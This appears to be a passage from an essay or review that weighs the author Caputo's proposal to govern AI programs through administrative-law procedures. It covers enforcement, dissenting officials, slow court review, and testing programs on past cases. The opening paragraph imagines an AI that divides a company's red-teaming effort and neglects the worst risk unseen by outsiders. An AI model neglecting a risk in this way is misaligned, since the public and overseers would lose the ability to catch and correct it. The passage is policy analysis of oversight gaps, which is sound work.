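Caputo accepts that administrative law often does not fit the problems of governing AI, but he does not go through its failures, one of which is enforcement. A legislature can rewrite a public agency's mandate, and people can challenge the agency's decisions in court. Caputo's examples are largely about AI companies, where his rules are only company policy unless somebody outside the company can enforce them. In one example, a company lets an AI decide how to divide its *red-teaming*, the deliberate attempts to make a model do harm. If the AI neglected the worst risk, the public would probably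 never find out, and it is unclear who could sue. The executives who wrote the AI's mandate would also judge its reasons, and they would profit from the model's release.

Administrative law also benefits from officials who disagree in memos that a court may later read, or who resign or talk to journalists when their superiors ignore the evidence. Copies of a program leave records too, but if the program misinterprets its mandate, no copy is likely to flag the error.

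Public consultation and court review can also be slow. An agency may take months to consult the public on a rule, and courts usually act only after somebody sues. A program could decide a whole year's applications before a judge heard the first complaint. Consultation and court review therefore suit the program's mandate and pass mark better than its individual decisions, which need quicker checks, such as re-examinations.

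Programs are easier to oversee than agencies in one respect, because they can be tested on past cases. Before giving its program any power, the boiler agency can run it on last year's cases to see how it would have decided them, and it can repeat the test after every update. Lawmakers rely on procedure partly because they can't test a new agency this way. For boilers, testing could serve much of the purpose that required reasons serve for agencies. Testing can establish much less about rare decisions, such as the release of an AI model, so overseeing them depends more on procedure, and the companies that make those decisions mostly write their own procedures.
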